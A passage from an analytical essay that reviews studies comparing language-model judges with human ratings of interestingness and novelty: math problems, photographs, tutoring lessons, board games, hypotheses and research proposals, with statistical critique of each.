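The sum 28 + 13 may account for a good part of the agreement. Suppose that a model's ratings of the other 17 problems have no relation to people's, and that both sets have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Then $R^2$ is zero. Now suppose that the model and the people both give the sum a 10. For $n$ problems in total, with the easy one lying $d$ points below the others' average and a standard deviation of $s$ among the others, the correlation becomes

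$$r=\frac{d^2}{d^2+n s^2}=\frac{2500}{2500+1800}\approx 0.58$$

so $R^2$ rises from 0 to 0.34. The model has learned only that contest problems are more interesting than simple addition, and it still can't tell a good contest problem from a dull one.

Larger samples reduce the effect but don't remove it. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (2024) started with 200 points whose correlation was 0.231. Adding one extreme point, and then a second in various positions, produced correlations from 0.186 to 0.377 but barely changed a correlation based on ranks.

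The sum can also inflate the human figure, since both halves of the panel would presumably find it dull. *Semantic projection* (2018) compared a language-based measure of objects' features with human ratings, then removed the most extreme items one by one to check that they weren't producing the match. The match remained, but people's median agreement with one another fell from 0.80 to 0.66. Recomputing both the models' $R^2$ and the noise ceiling without the controls would therefore be a fairer test than recomputing the models' $R^2$ alone.

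### The spread of opinion

A correlation between average ratings doesn't measure how much people disagree or whether a model uses the scale as people do. If people's averages for three problems are 40, 60 and 80 and a model's are 70, 75 and 80, the correlation is perfect, even though the model rates all three as fairly interesting.

Mishra and colleagues used the *Wasserstein distance* to compare whole sets of ratings. It is the smallest average distance that ratings must move along the scale to turn one set into the other. For two sets of equal size, we can calculate it by sorting both, pairing the ratings in order, and averaging the gaps within the pairs.

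Suppose four people rate a problem 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model sampled four times gives 48, 50, 50 and 52. Both averages are 50. Paired in order, the ratings differ by 28, 10, 10 and 28, so the average distance is 19 points. This model would predict the average exactly but would not show how much people disagreed.

The table shows the distances that Mishra and colleagues measured on their 0-to-100 scale. A model's *temperature* setting controls how random its answers are.

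| Ratings compared | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Best pool of four models, against people | 9.07 |
| One half of the people, against the other half | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B at temperature 1.0, against people | 12.4 |
| Mistral 7B at temperature 0.3, against people | 19.0 |
| GPT-5, against people | 21.5 |

Mistral 7B, one of the smallest and weakest models in the study, gave ratings closer to people's than any other single model did. This is less surprising given that raising its temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut its distance from the human ratings by a third without changing its mathematical knowledge. A higher temperature can make a model's ratings of a problem spread more like people's, but that spread comes from random sampling rather than from differences between people.

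A large distance can also have more than one cause. A model might rate everything 20 points too high, or its ratings might have the right average but vary too little. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tested models as stand-ins for people making business decisions, splits the distance into a part due to the average and a part due to the spread. Subtracting a constant corrects the first part but not the second.

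Other comparisons with people show a similar gap, though its size depends on the setup. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), two halves of a human sample differed by 0.05 on a survey of beliefs about a just world, while model-generated answers differed from people's by 0.19 on average. This difference mostly ranged from 0.04 to 0.36 across combinations of model and settings, so the best combinations matched people's answers about as closely as a second group of people did.

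Pooling several models' ratings produced the best result in *A Matter of Interest*. If one model tends to give a problem 30 and another gives it 70, their combined ratings cover more of the range of human ratings than either model's do alone. Adding models from the same family helps less because their ratings mostly duplicate one another. The average correlation between models' interestingness ratings was 0.95 within the OpenAI family and 0.90 within the Qwen family at temperature 1.0. A background review in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a similar finding that several small judges from different model families can together match people's ratings more closely than a single large one.

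The pool's 9.07 is slightly below the 9.5 between human halves, but a perfect imitator of people, sampled many times and compared with the full panel, should score around 4.8. Groups from the same population differ by chance, by an amount roughly proportional to $\sqrt{1/n+1/m}$ for groups of $n$ and $m$ ratings, so the imitator should be about half as far from the full panel as the two halves are from each other. The pool is also the best of 495 possible sets of four models from the twelve, so its result may be partly luck. A test on new problems would show how much of the result is due to luck.

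For a curriculum, the average rating matters more than the spread, because the system usually acts on a single score per task. The spread matters when a system chooses problems for many different people. A problem that half of them love and half find tedious may be worth including even if one that everyone finds mediocre is not.

### Interest, difficulty and reasons

The models' ratings of interest followed their ratings of difficulty much more closely than people's did. The $R^2$ between the two was at least 0.83 for ten of the twelve models, including GPT-5 (0.86) and o3 (0.96). At 0.96, o3's interestingness score added little information to its difficulty score. Mistral 7B at temperature 1.0 had the weakest relationship, with an $R^2$ of 0.41, but its extra randomness would weaken any relationship in its ratings.

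The prompt may have strengthened the link, because the models gave both scores in one response and the first score could have influenced the second. However, people also rated both together, and their scores were less closely linked.

The same confusion affects evidence from the four models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. The first version of *A Matter of Interest* linked longer chains to problems the models rated as interesting, while the revision links them to problems the models rated as difficult. When the two scores are nearly interchangeable, it is unclear which one the longer reasoning reflects. On the Olympiad problems, longer reasoning was no longer linked to higher interest scores.

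*How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) found that measures of difficulty taken from language models matched human difficulty scores poorly, although the human scores correlated strongly with how people performed on the problems. A curriculum that used such a model to find interesting problems might actually select problems the model rates as hard. That could waste practice, as with the wooden clock in the carpentry shop example.

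The Olympiad competitors often valued simplicity rather than difficulty. Their three most common reasons for finding a problem interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated theorems, and an elegant solution. The models chose from the same list of reasons, but their choices matched people's only weakly. A model can rank problems much as people do while giving different reasons, if both sets of reasons usually favour the same problems. Its ranking is then likely to differ from people's on problems that only one set of reasons favours, such as a long and difficult calculation with nothing elegant about it.

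### Problems written by the models

For the revised version, Mishra and colleagues had three models write 30 problems each. They chose models whose earlier ratings had matched the distribution of people's ratings to different degrees. Mistral 7B was the closest, Qwen 235B Thinking was in between, and o3 was the furthest. After removing invalid problems, they showed 24 of the rest to 30 new Prolific participants, in two batches of twelve problems with fifteen raters each. The participants did not know that models had written the problems.

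People liked some of the problems, and gave the highest average rating, 82.6, to one from Qwen. In it, the solver has to count "balanced" four-digit numbers, whose digits in odd positions have the same sum as those in even positions.

Predicting which machine-written problems people would like was much harder. The best model's correlation with people's ratings was only 0.336, which was not statistically significant ($p=0.109$). That is an $R^2$ of 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the worst model on the original problems. A model's agreement with people on the original problems did not significantly predict its agreement on the machine-written ones.

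This is the study's most important result for learning systems. OMNI-EPIC's GPT-4o check evaluates only tasks written by another model, as do similar filters in systems that train theorem provers on problems they generate themselves. A developer might test several models on human-written tasks and choose the one that agrees best with people as the judge. On this evidence, the developer might learn almost nothing from that test about how well the judge will evaluate model-written tasks.

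Human-like ratings also don't seem to guarantee that a model will write good problems. Mishra and colleagues had three models write problems and rejected 12 as invalid. All 12 came from Mistral 7B, the model whose ratings were closest to people's, and made up 40% of its output.

### Possible reasons for the drop

The models may have done better on the original problems because those were easier to tell apart. They included the sum 28 + 13, and any competent judge can separate simple addition from a contest problem. Among the machine-written problems for which Mishra and colleagues give ratings, the lowest rating was 43.5. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) found that automatic measures of audio and video quality correlated less with human ratings when the items were all close in quality. A model could therefore judge both sets equally well and still have a much lower correlation on the machine-written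 problems.

This would help explain the result but would hardly make it more reassuring. A working system mostly chooses among candidates that already look plausible. If the models succeeded earlier mainly by rejecting an obviously dull problem, that success was not good evidence that they could make these finer choices.

Noisier human ratings probably also contributed. Fifteen people rated each machine-written problem, compared with about 35 in the first study. In the published examples, the 95% interval around a problem's average rating is roughly ±13 points, which implies a standard error of nearly 7. The averages appear to have a standard deviation of 10 or 11. On those figures, about two-fifths of their variance is noise, and the ceiling for $R^2$ is near 0.6 instead of 0.91. An $R^2$ of 0.11 is poor even against that lower ceiling. The 0.6 is a rough estimate from the highest- and lowest-rated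 problems, and it may be too low because the same people rated a whole batch, so a generous rater raises the average of every problem in it.

One of the most popular problems defines $d$ and $i$ through two pairs of equations and asks for the remainder when $d$ is divided by $i$. As printed, the equations give $d=11.4$ and $i=3$, so the problem has no ordinary whole-number remainder. It still passed the validity checks and received an average interest rating of 75.3, the second highest in its batch. People can rate a problem on a first impression without solving it, and probably few of these raters worked this one through. An agent trained on it would be practising a defective question, even if the model's score closely matched people's.

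The models may also have been trained on the original problems or very similar ones. Contest questions and discussions of them are common online, so some of the earlier agreement could reflect opinions in the training data. New problems would remove that help, but familiarity could also have the opposite effect. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites evidence that model judges recognise and favour their own output, and that this preference is linked to how familiar the text seems. The 24 problems came from three models, about eight each, which is too few to measure such favouritism with any confidence.

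### How much the small sample leaves open

The best model's correlation with people, 0.336 across 24 problems, has a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.65, so the model might have had no real agreement with people or enough to be useful. With this many problems, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.40, the measured one would reach that threshold only about half the time. Detecting a true correlation of 0.336 with 80% probability would take roughly 67 problems.

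The sample is even weaker evidence that agreement on one set doesn't predict agreement on the other. Each model is a single data point, so if all twelve are included, the correlation between their two scores has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant. The scores are also so noisy that even a strong underlying relationship could miss that threshold. It is therefore too early to conclude that testing a judge on human-written problems is useless.

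The drop in agreement is better established. The interval for the best correlation on the original problems, about 0.71 to 0.96, lies entirely above the interval for the best correlation on the machine-written ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although the controls and the difference in noise between the two sets of human ratings may account for much of it.

### A larger test with theorems

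*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) found a similar weakness with far more items. Gangloff relied on mathematicians' existing selections instead of new ratings. For example, some theorems are listed as main results in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Given only the statements, a language-model judge ranked a listed main result above an unlisted theorem from the same branch of mathematics 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

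The judge did much worse when the alternatives were close variants of the real theorem. For each of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants, such as a special case or a weaker version, and kept only those that a theorem-proving program could prove. With trivial variants removed, the judge put the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. The judge clearly had some relevant knowledge, but it still chose a machine-written variant more often than the real theorem.

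This test is hard to apply directly to machine-written problems because Gangloff compared real theorems with generated ones, whereas Mishra and colleagues compared generated problems with each other. The judge was also a 2024 model, Qwen2.5-32B, and a current one might do considerably better. Memory of published work seems unlikely to explain the judge's successes, at least on research papers, because the judge picked out authors' main results slightly better in papers posted after its release than in older ones.

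An agent that explores mathematics will produce many such variants, and Gangloff suggests comparing them by what each one helps the agent prove. This would partly replace judging how interesting a variant is with measuring how useful it is. Testing each variant would take computation, but a variant would gain no advantage from merely resembling interesting mathematics.

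## Images, lessons and board games: agreement in three other domains

Three research teams tested agreement in 2025, one on photographs, one on English lessons and one on new board games. Each team asked its question in a different format, and the format strongly affected what the results could show.

### Photographs: when nearly everything is interesting

In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) used 1,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For each one, they asked five paid crowdworkers whether the image was interesting to them, yes or no. They then asked each of three models that accept images a similar question five times. The majority answer was the verdict, which counted as consistent if at least four of the five answers matched.

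| Judge | Images with a consistent verdict | Share of those rated interesting | Agreement with people, where people were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9% | 99.9% | – |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 95.3% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 93.1% | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 76.2% | 81.4% | 77.3% |

A program that answered yes every time, without looking at the photographs, would have matched people 99.9% of the time, which is better than all three models. The high agreement figures for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 are therefore less impressive than they look. Llama 3.2 probably had the highest agreement of the three because it said yes to almost everything.

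The human answers are hardly more informative. If all five workers had ignored the photographs and said yes 90% of the time, they would have given a consistent verdict on 91.9% of images, and it would almost always have been yes, just as in the study. The totals are therefore no evidence that the workers preferred some photographs to others, though they don't prove that the workers ignored them. Abdullahu and Grabner call the single-image results meaningless and suggest that people and models look for something interesting when asked to.

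The same habit could affect learning systems, and it may be one reason why GPT-4o rejected only one task in OMNI-EPIC's best-documented run.

### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what their overall habits would produce by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

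Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In an invented example, two raters judge 200 photographs, and each says yes to 95% of them. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and both would say no with probability 0.05 × 0.05, so $p_e$ is 0.905. If they agree on 93% of the photographs, kappa is (0.93 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. Each rater rejects ten photographs, but they both reject only three. This low overlap is hard to see from the 93% figure because both raters approved 183 of the 186 photographs they agree on.

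People gave a consistent verdict on 919 images and found only one of them uninteresting. GPT-4o agreed with them on about 860. Kappa is about 0.03 if GPT-4o also found that image uninteresting and just below zero if it didn't. With only one uninteresting image in the set, a good judge had almost no chance to do better than a bad one, so the low kappa isn't evidence that GPT-4o judges photographs badly.

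### Choosing between two photographs

Abdullahu and Grabner next made 2,500 random pairs from the same images and asked five workers per pair which photograph was more interesting. A model has to choose one photograph from each pair, so it can't score well by calling every image interesting, and random guesses match people's choices half the time.

A comparison also avoids disputes about where "interesting" begins. Suppose two people both rate one photograph 5 out of 10 and another 6, but one calls anything above 3 interesting and the other anything above 7. They would disagree about both photographs in a yes-or-no survey but pick the same one from the pair. However, their choice doesn't show whether either photograph is any good, and a curriculum that chooses tasks this way can assign a pointless one if the alternative is worse.

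At least four of the five workers agreed on 56.3% of pairs, compared with the 37.5% expected if they had all chosen at random. People therefore share some preferences, but many pairs were too close, or too dependent on personal taste, for four workers to agree.

GPT-4o had a serious order bias in this format. Abdullahu and Grabner ran every pair in both orders, and in 36% of pairs the model chose whichever image came second. They dropped those pairs. On the remaining 1,599, GPT-4o matched the human majority 66.2% of the time overall, 73.8% where people had a clear preference and 56.5% where they didn't. With chance at 50%, the first two figures correspond to kappas of about 0.32 and 0.48. The 66% agreement on pairs is therefore much better evidence of shared judgment than the 93.6% on single images.

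A working system would still have to handle the dropped pairs. If it showed the model each pair once in random order, it would agree with people on about half of the dropped pairs, and its overall agreement would fall to roughly 60%. Running both orders and recording a tie when the answers conflict would avoid this, but would take twice as many model calls.

GPT-4o's lead over simpler methods was modest. On pairs where people had a clear preference, picking the photograph with more Flickr comments matched their preference 68.0% of the time, and using a model that scores beauty matched it 68.3% of the time. Agreement varied greatly with the subject, from 94% for a group of images showing trains and stations to 40% for one showing people on stage with guitars.

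GPT-4o also could not simulate different audiences. Abdullahu and Grabner told it that it was a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and in one of two age groups. Its answers were identical for all eight combinations on the 116 pairs that remained after they removed those with the order fault. The prompts changed its choices only for stereotyped pictures, such as a blue car and a pink flower.

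### Turning comparisons into scores

A curriculum usually needs a score for each task, and comparing every pair among 1,000 tasks would take 499,500 comparisons. Abdullahu and Grabner trained a small ranking model that avoids this. An existing network called CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and the ranking model learns a set of weights $w$ that combine those numbers into one score. For images $a$ and $b$, it estimates the probability that people prefer $a$ as

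$$\sigma\big(w\cdot\text{CLIP}(a)-w\cdot\text{CLIP}(b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights until the preferred image in each pair tends to have the higher score. The model can then score a new image without comparing it to anything.

They trained one version on people's choices and another on GPT-4o's, then tested both on people's choices for new pairs. The version trained on people was right 77.5% of the time (± 2.5 points across repeated splits of the data), and the one trained on GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time (± 3.4), so GPT-4o's labels are a usable but imperfect substitute. They also saved little money, because the human labels cost only about $125 before fees, at one cent per answer.

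Both versions did much worse on frames from film trailers. The supplement to *Visual Interestingness Decoded* reports that GPT-4o matched people on 60.1% of pairs of these frames. The ranking models reached 59.3% with human labels and 59.2% with GPT-4o's. Many of the frames were dark or entirely black, and a single frame gives little idea of the story. Human labels gave almost no advantage over GPT-4o's, probably because people's preferences among the frames were hard to predict.

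### English lessons: small models trained on people's ratings

In *IntrEx*, Tan, Parvatham and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of one-to-one English lessons held in online chatrooms. The raters, who spoke English as a second language, imagined themselves as the teacher or the student and rated the other's messages from 0 to 4. Ninety-six people rated individual messages, and 48 others rated *sequences*, which are parts of a lesson spent on one activity, such as going over homework. Three people rated each message or sequence.

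In a pilot study, raters agreed poorly with one another and found the work tiring. Tan and colleagues therefore showed each message beside a deliberately boring version written by a language model. This is a compromise between rating and comparing, because raters still give each message a number but all see the same boring version beside it.

Tan and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic related to kappa that works better when most answers fall in one category. They gave partial credit for near misses, so ratings of 3 and 4 counted as three-quarters of a match. Agreement was 0.40 for messages and 0.58 for sequences. Sequences may be easier to judge because they are longer, but their raters also earned a £3 bonus if their group of three agreed closely enough. The bonus gave them a reason to guess the others' ratings instead of reporting their own interest.

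The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) small language models on the sequence ratings and tested them on the message ratings. Unlike the "base" models, the "instruct" models had already learned to follow instructions.

| Model | AC2 before fine-tuning | AC2 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses around the midpoint | 0.349 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.442 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.466 | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.361 | 0.514 |
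| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.365 | 0.514 |
| Mistral-7B-Base | 0.213 | 0.159 |
| Llama3-8B-Base | 0.258 | 0.234 |

Before fine-tuning on human ratings, both small instruct models did barely better than random guessing. Afterwards, they outperformed GPT-4o, a far larger model without that fine-tuning. The same training made both base models worse, so human ratings helped only models that could already handle a rating task.

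This test also has a base-rate problem, in a different form. Random guesses scored an AC2 of 0.349, not zero, and Tan and colleagues don't report the score of a model that always answers 2. If 45% of the true ratings were 2, another 45% were 1 or 3, and the rest were 0 or 4, always answering 2 would score about 0.76 by the standard AC2 formula, well above every model in the table. Fine-tuning may have taught the models which messages people like, or only where on the scale people's ratings tend to fall. A correlation between the models' ratings and people's would help distinguish these possibilities.

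The test lessons weren't new to the fine-tuned models either, because the models had trained on much of the same text. The sequence ratings covered 259 of the 260 lessons, and the message ratings came from about a quarter of the same lessons. Different people supplied the two sets of ratings, but Tan and colleagues mention no step to keep the same lessons out of both sets.

Word count predicted raters' interest in a message better than any other measured feature, although interest fell again for very long messages. A model could therefore gain some agreement with the raters by preferring longer messages. A tutoring system that chose its replies by such a model's scores might just become wordier.

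### Board games: closer to people, then further away

Board games let researchers compare a judgment of taste, how fun a game is, with a judgment that has a correct answer, how fair it is. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented variants of noughts and crosses with different boards and rules. Across 121 games, 246 people rated how fun a game would be and 238 others judged how fair it was. About 20 people answered each question for each game, on a scale from 0 to 100, before playing it. People gave the highest fun rating to a game in which players try not to get three in a row on a 5-by-5 board.

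The fairness question had two parts, the chance $d$ of a draw and the chance $w$ that the first player wins if there is no draw. Together they give the first player's expected payoff, $(1-d)(2w-1)$, which is 0 for a fair game and 1 for a certain win. Someone who puts the chance of a draw at 40% and the first player's chance of winning otherwise at 70% predicts a payoff of 0.24.

When the researchers split the raters into random halves, the $R^2$ between the halves' averages was 0.82 for fairness and 0.60 for fun. People disagreed more about fun, as we would expect, but they still agreed enough that a model could try to predict their average ratings.

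Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked a range of language models the same questions, 20 times per game. Most of the games were new, so the models probably couldn't rely on opinions in their training data, as they might have with math contest problems.

For fairness, the fit between OpenAI's models and people's judgments rose from GPT-4 to the reasoning models o1 and o3, then fell with GPT-5. The models' judgments kept getting closer to the result of perfect play, which the researchers could estimate for 78 of the games. The $R^2$ with perfect play was 0.38 for GPT-4 when it reasoned in words, 0.50 for o1, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5, compared with 0.62 for people. GPT-5 was therefore closer to perfect play than the people it was supposed to match.

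One game has a 5-by-5 board on which three in a row wins, but the first player can win only diagonally. People estimated its payoff at 0.12 on average, which is nearly fair. GPT-5's estimate was −0.63 at its lowest reasoning setting, −0.21 at the middle one and 1.00, a certain win for the first player, at the highest. Over all the games, raising the reasoning setting of o3 or GPT-5 hardly changed how closely their estimates matched people's, so the difference between the two models doesn't come simply from how long they reason.

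It may come partly from how the models interpret the question. The prompt asked them to assume that both players play "reasonably". When Collins and colleagues changed this to "optimally", o3's answers moved about as close to perfect play as GPT-5's, which got hardly any closer. So o3 had been adjusting for ordinary players, but GPT-5 apparently had not. The same mistake could harm a curriculum, because a game that an expert sees as already decided may still be a real contest for beginners, including agents early in training.

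Models that answered immediately matched people's judgments of fun poorly. Reasoning in words generally helped, but more advanced models weren't consistently closer to people. Nearly all the written reasoning that Collins and colleagues could inspect mentioned strategy and challenge. Between 48% and 86% of answers mentioned balance, depending on the model, which may explain some of the differences in scores. The models also generally used far less reasoning to judge fun than to judge fairness, although fun is harder to define.

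A much simpler method predicted fun well. For the original study, Collins and colleagues wrote a program that plays like a beginner, looking only one move ahead. From its simulated games they calculated how balanced each game was, how much thinking helped compared with moving at random, and how long play lasted. A regression fitted to people's ratings with these measures reached an $R^2$ of 0.57. This is close to the limit of 0.60, though the noise ceiling is nearer 0.87 if 0.60 is an uncorrected figure for half-sized groups. Adding the number of ways a game's rules differed from noughts and crosses improved the predictions very little, so this kind of novelty was a poor guide to what people expected to enjoy.

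### Comparing the three studies

| | Photographs | Lessons | Board games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Yes or no, then a choice of two | 0 to 4, beside a boring version | 0 to 100, before any play |
| People per item | 5 | 3 | About 20 |
| Agreement among people | At least four of five agreed on 56.3% of pairs | AC2 of 0.40 for messages and 0.58 for sequences | $R^2$ between halves of 0.60 for fun and 0.82 for fairness |
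| Effect of training on human ratings | 77.5% correct, against 73.4% with GPT-4o's labels | AC2 of the small instruct models rose from about 0.36 to 0.51 | A regression reached an $R^2$ of 0.57; no language model was fine-tuned |

The three domains can't be ranked by agreement, because the agreement figures use different statistics and averages over 20 people are steadier than ratings from three. Fairness and fun can be compared within the board-game study, because the same kind of raters judged the same games on both. People agreed more about fairness, which has a correct answer, than about fun.

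For anyone building a filter, question format matters most. The same model and photographs gave a kappa near zero with a yes-or-no question and about 0.32 when the photographs were compared in pairs. A developer testing a yes-or-no filter should include plenty of items that people clearly find dull and report how an "always yes" filter would have scored.

Training on human ratings helped in both the photograph and lesson studies. The photograph study gives clearer evidence because only the source of the labels changed, but the gain was about four points and disappeared on film trailers. The board-game regression suggests that researchers could rely less on human ratings for some tasks by measuring a few properties through simulation and using the ratings only to weight them.

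None of the three teams trained an agent on its scores, and Tan and colleagues did not measure whether interesting lessons taught students more. The board-game research came closest to linking ratings with behaviour. In a separate experiment, pairs of people played some of the games and could offer each other a draw. Across 142 offers, players were more likely to refuse in games that other people had expected to be fun. This analysis was exploratory, and it measured whether people chose to keep playing, not how much they learned.

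## Scientific hypotheses and research ideas: ratings before and after the work is done

People can rate a scientific hypothesis before it is tested, and the result can change how interesting it looks. Experimenters can therefore compare a research idea's ratings from before and after the work. Photographs and board games don't allow this comparison because they are already complete when people rate them.

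### Surprise as a reward

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that explores a dataset without a research question from a person. GPT-4o proposes a hypothesis about the data, plans an experiment, writes and runs the code, and analyses the result. The system then picks an earlier hypothesis to build on and repeats the process, up to 500 times per dataset. A score called *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how far evidence shifts a belief, guides the choice of hypothesis. Agarwal and colleagues used it instead of ratings of interestingness, which they considered too subjective.

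The system estimates GPT-4o's belief by prompting it 30 times to label the hypothesis true or false. It then adds the experiment's result to the prompt and collects 30 more answers. If $k_0$ of the first $n$ answers and $k_1$ of the second $n$ are "true", the estimated probabilities before and after the evidence are

$$\mu_0=\frac{1+k_0}{2+n},\qquad \mu_1=\frac{1+k_0+k_1}{2+2n}$$

The second estimate includes both rounds because GPT-4o otherwise drops its earlier belief once it gets evidence. In one check, its initial probability for the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. With 25 supporting and 25 opposing statements in the prompt, its new answers alone implied a probability of 0.51, while combining the two rounds gave 0.74.

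The reward is 1 if the estimate reaches or crosses one half, and 0 if it stays on the same side. The table shows three invented cases with $n=30$.

| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Estimate before | Estimate after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 24 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 16 | 13 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1 |

In the second case, the evidence reversed most of GPT-4o's answers, but the reward was zero. In the third, the answers were close to evenly split before and after the evidence, yet the reward was as high as in the first case, where they clearly reversed. Agarwal and colleagues addressed this in February 2026 with a reward that grows with the size of the shift. They also replaced the true-or-false answers with five levels of belief and an option to abstain.

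With the original reward, their search method found 5% to 29% more hypotheses that counted as surprising than other search methods did. The comparison is fair because all the methods used the same reward. But surprise was measured by GPT-4o's own answers, so the result can't show whether the discoveries were worth making. A search that runs hundreds of tests on one dataset and rewards unexpected results will probably also find some flukes.

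### Surprising to people, but no more interesting

Agarwal and colleagues also ran the search with three simpler rewards, for which GPT-4o directly rated each hypothesis as surprising, interesting or useful. They then had people with a master's degree or PhD in a technical or scientific field judge more than 500 of the resulting hypotheses, with three raters for each. Ratings in the table run from 0 to 1.

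| Reward that guided the search | Surprise to people | Interest to people | Usefulness to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o's rating of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o's rating of interestingness | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o's rating of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise has by far the best score in the first column, but it had an advantage. The survey asked raters how strongly they believed each hypothesis, not whether a result surprised them, so the researchers presumably counted a surprise when a rater's belief conflicted with the experiment. Bayesian surprise also depends on the experiment's result, whereas the question "is this hypothesis interesting to you?" concerns only the hypothesis. The gap between 0.67 and 0.15 is therefore good evidence that people and GPT-4o start with similar expectations, but weak evidence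 about how well GPT-4o judges interest.

Hypotheses from the Bayesian search surprised people about six times as often as those from the search that used GPT-4o's rating of surprise, but people found them no more interesting. These raters evidently did not equate interest with surprise. A search guided by GPT-4o's interestingness scores also failed to produce hypotheses that people found more interesting.

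Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interestingness lacks a clear enough meaning to guide such a search, but the data don't support so strong a conclusion. The prompt that generates experiments asks for "creative and interesting" ones whichever reward is used, so the scores may have had little room to improve. Averages near 0.75 also resemble the photograph survey's results, and like that survey, this test needed some clearly dull items. The raters also worked fast, typically spending 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses with four questions about each.

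### Novelty grades and the pull of the middle

Many systems that generate research ideas filter them by novelty rather than interestingness. The two qualities overlap, but an idea can have one without the other. Testing whether a language model adds better when each prompt names a different cheese is probably novel but dull. Repeating a famous but disputed experiment isn't novel, yet it could be very interesting. Novelty seems easier to judge, since it depends mainly on what earlier work contains.

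Language models nevertheless judge novelty poorly. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduced RINoBench, a set of 1,381 research ideas graded for novelty from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The ideas come from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. A language model condensed each paper into a short description of its idea, and the grades come from the conference reviewers' scores. The models under test received the idea, the grading scale, and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers.

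In a follow-up, *Think-Probe-Respond* (August 2026), Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa tested newer models on the same 277 test ideas. The table gives the best results from each study. Macro-F1 is the average F1 score across the five grades, on a 0–100 scale, and mean error is the average distance from the reviewers' grade. The last two rows are calculated from how often each grade occurs in the test set.

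| Judge | Macro-F1 | Mean error in grades |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.2 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.2 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 0.8 |
| Always answering 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Guessing each grade as often as it occurs | about 20 | 1.20 |

Always answering 3 would have come closer to the reviewers' grades than any model did in the first study. Guessing at random, in proportion to how common each grade is, would have given a higher macro-F1 than any model achieved in either study. Their macro-F1 was low because they mostly answered 3 or 4 and rarely used the ends of the scale. In the follow-up, five of the six models scored zero on both grade 1 and grade 5.

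The models' written reasons were much better than their grades, and often contained the same arguments as the reviewers'. Schopf and colleagues inferred that the models' internal judgments were more accurate than their grades. To recover these judgments, they trained a simple classifier on open models' internal activity at the end of their reasoning. The classifier raised macro-F1 to between 20.0 and 25.2 and used the extreme grades more often. The best of these scores beat proportional guessing, but the worst only equal it, so some of the improvement could come from learning how common each grade is.

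The grades are also an awkward standard because ICLR's reviewers used a different scale. They scored "novelty and significance" together, once for the technique and once for the experiments. Schopf and Färber averaged those scores, divided the averages into five ranges and wrote a new description for each. Grade 1, for example, became "All aspects already exist in prior work", which is probably too harsh for most papers that received it, so a model that applied the description literally would have been right to avoid that grade.

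The reviewers had also read complete papers, including the results, while the models judged a summary of the idea. This difference may explain some of the models' errors. Schopf and Färber removed the 45% of submissions on which reviewers differed by more than one point, so the benchmark leaves out the ideas whose novelty experts disputed most.

### How well experts agree on proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured that kind of disagreement directly in *TASTE*. They had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When one researcher scored one proposal above another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

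The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement with researchers from outside the pair was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for revised judgments with strong reported confidence, based on 65 comparisons. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with confident judgments and a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time.

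The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the preferences, and most others were close to chance. Some of the shortfall had little to do with research judgment. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' estimated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

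If experienced researchers barely agree on a first reading, a model that disagrees with one of them hasn't necessarily judged badly. Filtering for agreement gives a more consistent standard, but raters who agree can still be wrong about which research will turn out well.

### The same ideas before and after the research

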